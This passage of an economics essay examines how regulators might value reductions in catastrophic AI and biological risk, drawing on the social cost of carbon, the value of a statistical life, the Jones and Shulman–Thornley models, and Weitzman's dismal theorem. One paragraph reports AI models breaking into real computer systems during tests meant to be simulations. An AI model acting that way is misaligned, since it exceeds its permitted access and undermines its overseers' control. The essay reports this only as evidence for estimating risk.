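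Federal estimates from 2010 had handled the tail more crudely, by listing the 95th-percentile result alongside the averages. Neither method addresses economist Martin Weitzman's argument that the most extreme outcomes could dominate the whole estimate.

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) tried to fill part of the gap. They found 52 papers on the economics of climate tipping points, but only 21 had a basis in physical science. From these they rebuilt the models of eight tipping points inside a single larger model. Some of the changes are gradual, such as thawing permafrost. Others are events that can begin in any year, with a probability that rises with temperature.

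Adding all eight tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon from $52.03 to $64.80 a tonne, an increase of 24.5 percent. Methane escaping from the seabed accounted for 13.1 percentage points of this and thawing permafrost for 8.4. Two of the tipping points slightly lowered the cost. A slowdown in Atlantic Ocean circulation, for example, would spare some countries damaging warming.

The underlying studies leave a lot out, which partly explains why an increase of a quarter may seem small for changes on this scale. Amazon dieback adds only 0.1 percent because the model counts the carbon the forest would release but not the loss of the forest itself. When another group criticized the paper, Dietz and colleagues replied in 2022 that the estimates were informative, though probably a lower bound.

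The average also doesn't show the long tail of large increases. Across a wider range of assumptions, Dietz and colleagues found an average increase of 42.8 percent, and in about a tenth of the runs the cost at least doubled. When they assumed that people are more averse to risk, the expected increase rose to 58.2 percent while the median was only 22 percent, so a few runs with very large increases accounted for much of the average. The seabed methane release is especially uncertain, and changing only its assumed size moved the increase anywhere from 4.1 to 49.2 percent.

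These percentages don't apply directly to EPA's $190. The starting value of $52 is much lower, partly because the main version of the model leaves out effects on health and ecosystems. Raising $190 by 24.5 percent would give about $237, but adding 24.5 percent of $52, about $13, would give only about $203. Either figure would also double count some feedbacks that EPA's climate model already includes.

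Tipping points can still fit into a price per tonne, as long as each tonne makes the event slightly more likely. Suppose an event would cost $10 trillion, and every billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The cost per tonne is then

(0.001 × $10 trillion) ÷ 1 billion = $10

The event may be abrupt, but if its probability rises smoothly with emissions, an analyst can add $10 to the price of every tonne.

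### Where federal practice stands

Agencies began to use the social cost of carbon regularly after a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule in 2008. The Transportation Department had assigned no value to reducing carbon dioxide emissions, and the court held that the value "is certainly not zero". An interagency group set the figures from 2009 until President Trump disbanded it in 2017, and EPA switched to counting only domestic damage, at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. President Biden revived the group in 2021, and President Trump disbanded it again in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), some members of Congress questioned whether the method followed federal guidance, while others thought the estimates were outdated and too low.

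The current instructions are in a White House memorandum of May 5, 2025, Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. Agencies should consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, do the minimum the statute demands, and count only domestic effects unless the law requires more. If they estimate a change in tonnes, they should not put a dollar value on it. Clark expected agencies to need dollar values in "few to none" of their decisions. If an appeals court rules that a statute requires dollar values, the agency should consult the Justice Department about nonacquiescence, the practice of declining to follow a court's ruling in other cases.

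Clark's main reason is that the uncertainties are too great and dollar figures would mislead the public. Among the uncertainties, the memorandum lists the discount rate, future economic growth, population, technology, and whether human emissions are changing the climate. The scientific evidence that human emissions are changing the climate is overwhelming. The other uncertainties are real, but they affect most rules with distant benefits, and the objections to EPA's 2026 decision on fine particles apply here too.

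Several repeals have followed. In February 2026 EPA ended all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, saying the Clean Air Act did not authorize them. It estimated savings of more than $1.3 trillion but did not estimate the costs to health and the environment, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Repealed the Endangerment Finding and GHG Emissions Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2026).

In September, EPA repealed most of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants. EPA (2026) announced savings of more than $300 billion, while the Government Accountability Office's review for Congress, *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, cites a present value of $160 billion from EPA's analysis. The environmental group NRDC has sued over the repeal. In *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, NRDC staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) contrasted the $160 billion with a figure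 of $2.2 trillion and accused EPA of hiding the full impacts.

Zycher (2026) noted in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* that the administration announced in late October that it would also rescind the methane rule for which EPA had written its 2023 report. The 2023 values therefore have almost no role left in federal rulemaking, although other governments have drawn on them. Canada recommended identical values to its departments in April 2023.

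### What a price per unit requires

A single price can cover every tonne of carbon dioxide because:

- the tonnes are interchangeable;
- each one does a small amount of damage that adds to the rest;
- governments and companies can measure emissions;
- analysts can estimate the damage from observation.

A price for AI risk would need a unit with the same properties. The obvious candidate is training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model.

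Compute does well on measurement. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip averages 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, the total is

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 7.8 million = about 3 × 10^25 calculations

A developer will usually know these numbers, and a government could compare them with records of chip purchases and electricity use. But compute is linked to harm much more loosely than fuel is to carbon dioxide. Chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a tonne of a given coal releases, so measuring the fuel also measures the pollutant, while the danger from a given amount of compute varies.

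This is mainly because units of compute are not interchangeable. Carbon dioxide from a car in Ohio mixes with carbon dioxide from a power plant in India, and a tonne from either does the same damage. But two training runs that use the same amount of compute could produce a weather model and a model that can help design a pathogen. Analysts need separate prices for gases that behave differently, so EPA valued a tonne of methane emitted in 2020 at $1,600. They could try to set separate prices for different kinds of AI too, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer may not know all of them in advance. Training methods also improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

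Risk also depends on what happens after training, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. With the same training compute, a developer might restrict access to a model, monitor its users and protect it from theft, or might publish it for anyone to download. Some compute lowers risk, because developers use it to test models for dangerous behavior and to find security flaws before attackers do.

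The damage from AI is also unlikely to add up in small, equal amounts. One tonne is a tiny part of global emissions, so a million tonnes does nearly a million times the damage of one. But only a few developers train the largest AI models, and a single training run could account for much of the total risk. A model might be harmless until it can carry out some dangerous task from start to finish, so one more increase in scale could make a large difference.

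A reference catastrophe that kills 10,000 people makes the problem easier to see. At $10 million per death, the loss is $100 billion, leaving other losses out. Suppose 1,000 training runs of the same size together raise the yearly probability of this catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is

$100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million a year

or $10,000 for each run. If every run adds equally to the risk, $10,000 is the right price. But if one run creates all the risk, its price should be $10 million and the price of the other 999 should be zero. A uniform price of $10,000 would charge the dangerous run 0.1 percent of the harm it is expected to cause, and overcharge all the others.

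Analysts can still price a harm that has a threshold, as climate tipping points show. Physical models relate emissions to temperature, and temperature to the chance of crossing a tipping point. Analysts could price training compute in the same way if they knew how much each additional unit raises the probability of an AI catastrophe, but nobody has a comparable model for that.

Analysts can't yet build an equivalent for AI risk from observation. Decades of records on how heat affects deaths and harvests support a large part of EPA's estimate. Records also exist for smaller AI harms, such as fraud, and analysts could perhaps price some of them. But no AI system has caused anything like the reference catastrophe, and a count of frauds is a poor guide to how likely that catastrophe is.

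Climate economists also extrapolate. They project damage to 2300, at temperatures that modern societies have never experienced, and their estimates for seabed methane rest heavily on judgment. But in Dietz and colleagues' main estimate, most of the cost per tonne remains when the tipping points are removed. If analysts removed the unprecedented events from an estimate of catastrophic AI risk, almost nothing would be left to price.

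### Taxes on compute or on models

A government could nevertheless tax training compute. The tax would be fairly simple to collect, and it would probably reduce risk if larger runs tend to be more dangerous. Exempting runs below a set size would spare most universities and small companies. But careful and careless developers would pay the same tax on runs of the same size, so neither would have a reason to add safeguards. Developers could also avoid some of the tax by training smaller models more efficiently, or by giving a finished model more computing time to work on each problem. If the tax also covered safety testing, it would discourage some of the work that makes models safer.

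A charge on each model could follow the risk more closely. The regulator might base it on tests of dangerous abilities, the quality of the safeguards and the number of people with access. But the regulator would first have to estimate how much each model raises the probability of a catastrophe. If one expert puts the increase at 1 in 1 million a year and another at 1 in 10,000, the charge for the reference catastrophe would be $100,000 by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. With a reliable estimate of that increase, an analyst could value a safety rule directly, without a price per model.

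A government could also set a tax without estimating harm, by choosing a limit on total compute and raising the tax until developers stayed within it. Economists make similar calculations for climate targets, but EPA cautioned that the result is the cost of meeting the target and is "not an alternative way to value damages" in a benefit-cost analysis. Using such a tax rate to measure the benefits of an AI rule would be circular, because the rate would depend on a limit the government had already chosen.

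Even an accurate price per unit of compute would be little help in valuing a compute-reporting rule. Analysts value a carbon rule by the tonnes of emissions it cuts, but a reporting rule might not change how much compute developers use for training. Multiplying the price by the change in compute would then give a benefit of zero, even if officials used the reports to prevent a disaster. The analyst has to value the reduction in the probability of that disaster instead.

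## Putting a money value on a lower chance of catastrophe

The value of making a disaster less likely is the cut in its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause:

benefit = (probability without the rule − probability with the rule) × loss

If a rule lowers the yearly chance of the reference catastrophe (10,000 deaths, or $100 billion) from 1.0 percent to 0.9 percent, the tail-risk benefit is

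(0.010 − 0.009) × $100 billion = $100 million a year

or about 30 cents for each of 340 million Americans. Working from individual risk gives the same answer. The rule cuts the average American's yearly risk of death by 1 in 34 million, and at $10 million per expected death avoided, that cut is worth about 30 cents. Over 20 years, the benefit has a present value of about $1.5 billion at a 3 percent discount rate and $1.1 billion at 7 percent.

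Some rules make a disaster smaller instead of less likely. If evacuation plans halved the deaths in the reference catastrophe and its yearly chance stayed at 1 percent, the benefit would be 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million a year.

The probabilities are usually the hardest part to estimate, but the formula has limits even when they are known. It values every expected death at $10 million, whether a disaster would kill one person in a million or half the population. That is reasonable for the reference catastrophe, which would kill only 1 American in 34,000 even if it were certain to happen, but less so for the much larger disasters that some researchers fear from AI.

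### Risks too large for the value of a statistical life

Suppose everyone faces a 1 percent risk of death. If each expected death is valued at $10 million, removing the risk is worth $100,000 a person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) compares this with yearly economic output in the United States, which is about $85,000 a person. The comparison shows that people could not pay the full sum out of one year's income. It doesn't prove that the $100,000 is wrong, because the value of a statistical life covers perhaps 40 remaining years.

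Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the studies behind such values often concern cuts in risk of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who pays $1,000 for such a cut hardly notices the loss of income. Once they have paid $30,000, each further dollar is a real sacrifice, so they would pay less for the next cut.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Assume that a person consumes $56,000 a year and must pay out of a single year's consumption. Assume also that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, which is a common assumption in economics and the one Jones uses. If V is the value of a statistical life, C is yearly consumption and p is the risk removed, the most this person would pay is

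(p × V) ÷ (1 + p × V ÷ C)

| Risk of death removed | Value at $10 million per expected death | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $982 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,485 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $35,897 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $53,030 |

The standard value is almost exact for a risk of 1 in 10,000 and nearly three times too high for a risk of 1 in 100. The amount people would pay also depends on how long they have to pay it. If they could spread the cost of removing the 1 in 100 risk over ten years, they would pay about $85,000 in total, ignoring interest.

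### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much a country should spend each year to make human extinction from AI less likely. The model takes the development of AI as given. A typical American faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, ten years in the main version, and chooses what share of output to spend on reducing it until then. The main version assumes that:

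- the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything;
- money can remove at most half of it;
- spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption;
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

If S is total spending, measured in years of output, the remaining risk in percent is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1/2)^S

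Jones found that the best choice was to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, percent of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
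| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's output removes four fifths of the removable part | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The period is 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The best amount to spend can fall when spending is more effective, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the reduction in risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output. In about a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In about 65 percent of the runs, it was best to spend at least 1 percent of output, which is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

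These results are hard to reconcile with the basic formula. In the main version, spending a full year's output cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 a person but costs $85,000. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, for a cut in risk worth about $33,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The equations treat ten years of income as one unit but measure the value of life in single years of consumption. As a result, they compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of roughly one. Correcting this in the main version reduces the optimal level of spending to zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and a risk of 5 percent would justify spending the 8.3 percent of output that the draft gives for a risk of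 0.5 percent. The simulations use the same equations, so their average is probably too high as well.

Some government spending on AI risk may still be justified. The assumption about what a year's output can achieve is a guess, and the first few billion dollars may achieve far more per dollar than the rest. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This comparison offers some support for spending on AI risk, though Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

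### Shulman and Thornley's case for a catastrophe program

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of specific measures, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. The items they price add up to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to a ceiling of $400 billion.

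They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at about 1.85 percent over the next decade. They then assume that the program would lower this chance by 0.1 percentage points and calculate the benefit as follows:

1. At least 5 in 9 people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
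2. Among 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, the deaths avoided are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 percent reduces it to $646 billion.

So the benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, even with a low value of life, a high discount rate and all the costs paid at the start. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is a better estimate, which raises the ratio above 5. Also using the department's central value of life, $11.8 million, and a 3 percent discount rate raises it above 20. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for distant generations.

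The weakest step is the assumed cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match everything we know about our own. They claim the program would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The claim may well be true, but it restates the assumption more vividly without adding evidence.

The case is stronger for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. This argument is based on a disaster that has happened rather than a forecast of an unprecedented one. No comparable record exists for AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the program. A good benefit-cost ratio for the whole program is therefore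 weak evidence that any particular AI rule is worth its cost.

The standard value overstates what people would pay for large cuts in risk, but the error is fairly small here. At $10 million a life, the formula for payment out of one year's consumption implies that people would pay about 9 percent less than the standard value for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of catastrophe. For a 0.5-point cut they would pay about a third less, which still leaves a large benefit.

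A skeptic could instead value years of healthy life, as many health researchers do. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley estimate that cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $412 billion, only just above the cost. At the often-cited $50,000, the benefit would be about half that, and the program as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. They reply that nobody has updated the $50,000 figure for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s, and that many of the individual measures would pass the test anyway.

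Their program would cost about $2.2 million per expected American death avoided, compared with about $34 million in Jones's main version for the first year's worth of output. The two analyses disagree mostly because they differ on how much safety a dollar buys, and neither has good data on this.

### Premiums for risk aversion and irreversible loss

Analysts sometimes propose adding a premium to the expected loss because people dislike large risks. The usual economic reason is that a dollar matters more to people who have become poor. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so it quadruples when consumption halves. If there is a 1 percent chance that everyone loses half their consumption, the expected loss is 0.5 percent of consumption, but people would pay nearly 1 percent to avoid the risk. For a 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of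 consumption, they would pay only about 11 percent more than the expected loss.

The reference catastrophe is much smaller than either. It would cost $100 billion, about 0.35 percent of yearly US output, so the premium would be well under 1 percent if the whole country shared the loss. The premium could be larger if the loss fell on one uninsured city. The value of a statistical life already reflects how much people dislike risks to their own lives, so adding a general premium may count that dislike twice.

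The extinction risk people would accept for faster economic growth depends heavily on how risk-averse they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares slow growth without advanced AI to growth of 30 percent a year with a chance of immediate extinction. With low risk aversion, people would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction. With higher but still realistic risk aversion, they would accept a chance of only about 1 in 100,000, because satisfaction from consumption then has a ceiling, and even enormous wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable.

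Even with low risk aversion, Growiec and Prettner found that people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction. Such results are extreme, and a regulator could justify almost any decision by choosing the degree of risk aversion. An agency that adds a premium for risk aversion should also show the result without it.

Another kind of premium would depend on how people die. Shulman and Thornley note that EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended higher values for preventing deaths from cancer than from accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. They suggest the same applies to deaths from engineered pandemics and from famine after a nuclear war. This premium is easier to defend than a general one because researchers can ask people how they compare different kinds of death.

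Irreversible loss can justify a premium too, but only if waiting would teach the government something. Consider a technology that will bring a gain of $20 billion if it is safe, with a 10 percent chance that it instead causes a permanent loss of $100 billion. If the government approves it now, the expected net gain is

(0.9 × $20 billion) − (0.1 × $100 billion) = $8 billion

Suppose a year's wait would cost $1 billion in lost gains and show for certain whether the technology is safe. The government could then approve it only if it is safe, for an expected gain of

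0.9 × $19 billion = $17.1 billion

Waiting is therefore worth an extra $9.1 billion. If the government could withdraw a technology that proved dangerous after only $5 billion of damage, approving it now would have an expected gain of $17.5 billion and waiting would not be worthwhile. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who similarly showed that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its costs are irreversible.

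The premium here is the value of keeping a choice open. The expected loss already includes the full $100 billion, so adding a percentage just because the loss is permanent would count it twice. The value of keeping a choice open can also favor waiting to regulate, if a rule would force companies to make investments they could not recover.

### Lives abroad and future generations

Counting deaths outside the United States would change the result far more than most premiums would. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion people, with the same death rate in every country, only about 4 percent of the dead would be Americans. Under the current Circular A-4, the main estimate would exclude the other deaths.

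Shulman and Thornley argue for including foreign lives because saving them is morally important, and they note that the Biden administration's social cost of carbon counted damage abroad. They also give a practical reason for considering other countries' gains. A $1 trillion measure that lowered the chance of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would cost more than the $646 billion it was worth to Americans, but a group of countries could share the cost so that each gained more than it paid. The strength of this practical argument depends on how likely the countries are to reach an agreement.

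Extinction is harder to value because it would prevent future generations from being born as well as kill everyone alive. Some philosophers regard the loss of those future lives as overwhelmingly bad. Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on that view because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk, and because most voters would reject it.

They suggest counting what people alive today would pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters that would help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe. There is some precedent. In a 2010 rule on disabled access to public buildings, the Justice Department considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. This approach seems the best option for a regulatory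 analysis because it relies on the same principle as the value of a statistical life. The amount would have to come from surveys, though, and people may find it hard to say what they would pay for something so unfamiliar.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is a finite number. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that under some conditions it is not, a result known as the dismal theorem. The argument has four steps:

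1. The poorer a society becomes, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to it. Under the assumption used above, if consumption falls to a tenth, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much.
2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Because extreme disasters are rare, the data say very little about them.
3. Allowing for this uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. The probability still falls as outcomes get worse, but slowly. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
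4. If the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability falls, each worse outcome adds more to the total than the one before. The total then has no limit, and society should be willing to give up almost everything now to guarantee a little consumption later.

The table illustrates the last step with made-up probabilities. Each contribution is the probability multiplied by the value of an extra unit.

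| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Probability, very fat tail | Contribution | Probability, less fat tail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |

With the very fat tail, more extreme outcomes contribute more and more to the total, so the total depends entirely on where the analyst stops counting. The analyst can safely ignore the most extreme outcomes with the less fat tail, because their contributions shrink.

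Weitzman did not think society should pay an unlimited amount. An analyst can always make the amount finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, and Weitzman did so using a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole. A figure of 100 times yearly consumption gives a minimum of 1 percent of today's consumption, and a figure of 1,000 times gives 0.1 percent. Nobody knows which is right, and the estimated benefit can depend mainly on which figure the analyst chooses.

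Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions: that losing all consumption is infinitely bad, and that the tail is very fat. Under the first assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were far less than one in a trillion. People don't behave this way, and Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat such an outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely so. On the second assumption, the second set of probabilities in the table has a fairly fat tail but still gives a finite total.

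Nordhaus also noted that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, for example, the damage they would do should not affect how much a government spends on stopping smaller ones. Nordhaus used evidence about the ancient climate to put an upper limit on warming. He also found that past collapses in consumption were not extreme enough to produce the theorem's result.

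Nordhaus has the better argument about the theorem itself, at least for regulatory analysis. Agencies use a finite value of a statistical life, so even the death of every American has a finite value, about $3.4 quadrillion. Weitzman (2011) later put more weight on the basic ideas than on the technical details, and those ideas still cause trouble for analysts. Suppose a rule provides the $100 million annual benefit for the reference catastrophe and also lowers the yearly chance that all Americans die. Lowering that chance by 1 in 10 million would add $340 million a year, while lowering it by 1 in 1 billion would add only $3.4 million. No evidence could reliably distinguish between the two, yet the choice could decide whether the rule passes.

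Agencies can use a test that Nordhaus described for building codes. An analyst works out how far buildings should stand from a fault line, considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the cutoff lowered to 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, the rarest earthquakes don't matter much. If it keeps growing, the result depends on events that nobody understands well, and the agency should say so.

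### Why several catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

Adding together the benefits of preventing each catastrophe can give the wrong answer, even when each benefit is clear. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, illustrate this with two disasters that will each halve consumption at a known future date. Society can prevent either one by giving up a share of its consumption, both now and at that date.

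If only one disaster were coming, people would give up 33 percent of their consumption to prevent it. When both are coming, they would give up 40 percent to prevent just one, because the other will leave them poorer, which makes the consumption they save more valuable. But they would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, rather than 80 percent, because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last.

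Suppose that people would give up 40 percent of consumption to prevent either one of two disasters, and that preventing each costs 35 percent. Each project then passes a cost-benefit test on its own. After paying for the first, however, people would give up only 33 percent of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than it costs. It is therefore best to prevent only one disaster, although preventing both is better than preventing neither.

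Martin and Pindyck applied their full model to seven dangers, using rough estimates of how likely each is and what it would cost to prevent. With moderate risk aversion, the best plan was to prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With high risk aversion, the best plan included preventing a climate catastrophe but left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. In both cases, preventing any one of the seven passed a cost-benefit test when considered alone. The climate result changed because they estimated that a catastrophe was unlikely but would be very damaging, and greater risk aversion gives the worst outcomes more weight.

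This problem matters only when the costs or benefits are large relative to the whole economy. A rule worth 30 cents a person doesn't noticeably change how much people have to spend on other dangers, so an agency can assess it separately. Shulman and Thornley's program would cost about 0.14 percent of output a year, which is probably also small enough to assess separately. Spending on the scale Jones considered would be too large for that, and the government would have to compare it with other large programs at the same time.

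Smaller rules can still affect one another if they address the same danger. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen that has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever comes second would lower it by only 0.25. An agency that credited each measure with the full 0.5 points would overstate their combined benefit by a third.

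## Estimating the probability and how far a rule lowers it

A cut in yearly risk from 1.0 percent to 0.9 percent combines two estimates. One is the baseline probability, the chance of the disaster without the rule. The other is the share of that chance that the rule removes:

cut in probability = baseline probability × share removed

Here the baseline is 1 percent and the rule removes 10 percent of it. A baseline of 0.2 percent and a share of 50 percent would give the same cut, but an analyst would need quite different evidence to defend those figures. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut of 0.1 percentage points, which is about 5 percent of their baseline of 1.85 percent a decade.

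The share removed is usually the weaker number, because it depends on how people would behave under a rule that doesn't exist yet. It also has several parts. Suppose a rule covers the developers responsible for 80 percent of the risk, 90 percent of them comply, and the required safeguard stops half of the disasters they would otherwise cause. The share removed is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36 percent

If half of this reduction would have happened without the rule because developers were already adopting the safeguard, that half belongs in the baseline. The baseline risk is then smaller, and the rule removes only about 22 percent of it.

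### Banking crises and reactor accidents

Bank regulators can estimate the baseline probability of a crisis from history. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international bank standards, assessed the effect of requiring more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. It found that a country has a banking crisis about once every 20 to 25 years, a yearly chance of 4 to 5 percent. Its middle estimate of the total loss from a crisis was 63 percent of a year's output, so lowering the yearly chance by one percentage point was worth about 0.6 percent of output a year.

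The committee estimated the share of crisis risk removed by averaging the results of several statistical models. Raising capital from 7 to 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets lowered the yearly chance of a crisis by about a third, from 4.6 to 3.0 percent. Raising capital from 10 to 11 percent removed a similar share, but the chance fell only from 1.4 to 1.0 percent, so the benefit was a quarter as large. These shares are less certain than the baseline because few banking systems had ever held that much capital, so the models had to extrapolate.

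Serious reactor accidents are too rare for this approach, so nuclear engineers multiply the failure rates of components, which they can observe. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, its emergency generators all fail in 1 of 1,000 such cases, and half the time nobody restores power before the core is damaged. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is

(1/20) × (1/1,000) × (1/2) = 2.5 in 100,000

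The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a much more detailed model of this kind for its 1988 rule on station blackouts, which requires plants to cope with a complete loss of alternating-current power for a set time. It estimated that the rule would lower the chance of core damage by an average of 2.6 in 100,000 per reactor each year, at a total cost of about $60 million for 100 reactors. A 2003 review put the actual reduction at 3.2 in 100,000. This suggests that plants carried out the rule well, but the review used the same kind of model, so it doesn't show that the model is right.

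Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures can give a badly wrong result when one event causes several of them. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. An analyst who treated those failures as independent would have greatly underestimated the probability of the accident.

AI has neither a long record of disasters nor components with known failure rates. Near misses could eventually help, but counts of them are incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic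 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Even a complete count from Anthropic would cover only one developer, and analysts would still need to know how often such incidents lead to a catastrophe.

### A forecast of biological risk

Without such records, analysts mostly rely on expert judgment. The most useful survey for a regulator is probably the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which covers large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Both groups then estimated the probability again under a series of hypothetical AI capabilities and safeguards.

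The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

The estimate for safeguards comes from a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent without new safeguards and 0.4 percent with them. The safeguards included measures to stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions (jailbreaking), a ban on publishing the most advanced models for download, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove 68 percent of the total risk, or about 89 percent of the increase due to AI.

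An analyst can't credit a new rule with all of that 68 percent. The figure covers a package of measures, and some developers already protect their models against jailbreaking, so part of the reduction belongs in the baseline. A compute reporting rule would impose none of the measures directly.

These are also conditional forecasts, which are easy to mistake for estimates of cause and effect. A forecaster told that AI has matched top virologists may infer that AI is advancing quickly in general, and raise their estimate of the risk for that reason too. A government that requires DNA screening is probably also more careful in other ways. Some of the gap between two conditional forecasts may therefore come from what forecasters infer from the condition rather than from its effect.

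Many forecasts cover several years, and the analyst has to convert them into yearly risks. If P is the probability over n years and the risk is constant, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

which turns Shulman and Thornley's 1.85 percent a decade into about 0.19 percent a year. The risk may not be constant, however. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applied a similar conversion to forecasts of pandemics that kill more than 1 percent of humanity. Experts expected the yearly risk from engineered pathogens to nearly double after 2030, then decline after 2050. A rule that lasts for decades needs a baseline that changes over time.

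### Models that multiply stages

A risk model can make expert judgments easier to examine by splitting one large guess into several smaller ones. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for epidemics started by one person or a very small group. The model has six inputs:

- how many people have a given level of training;
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
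- what share of those the authorities or other barriers would stop;
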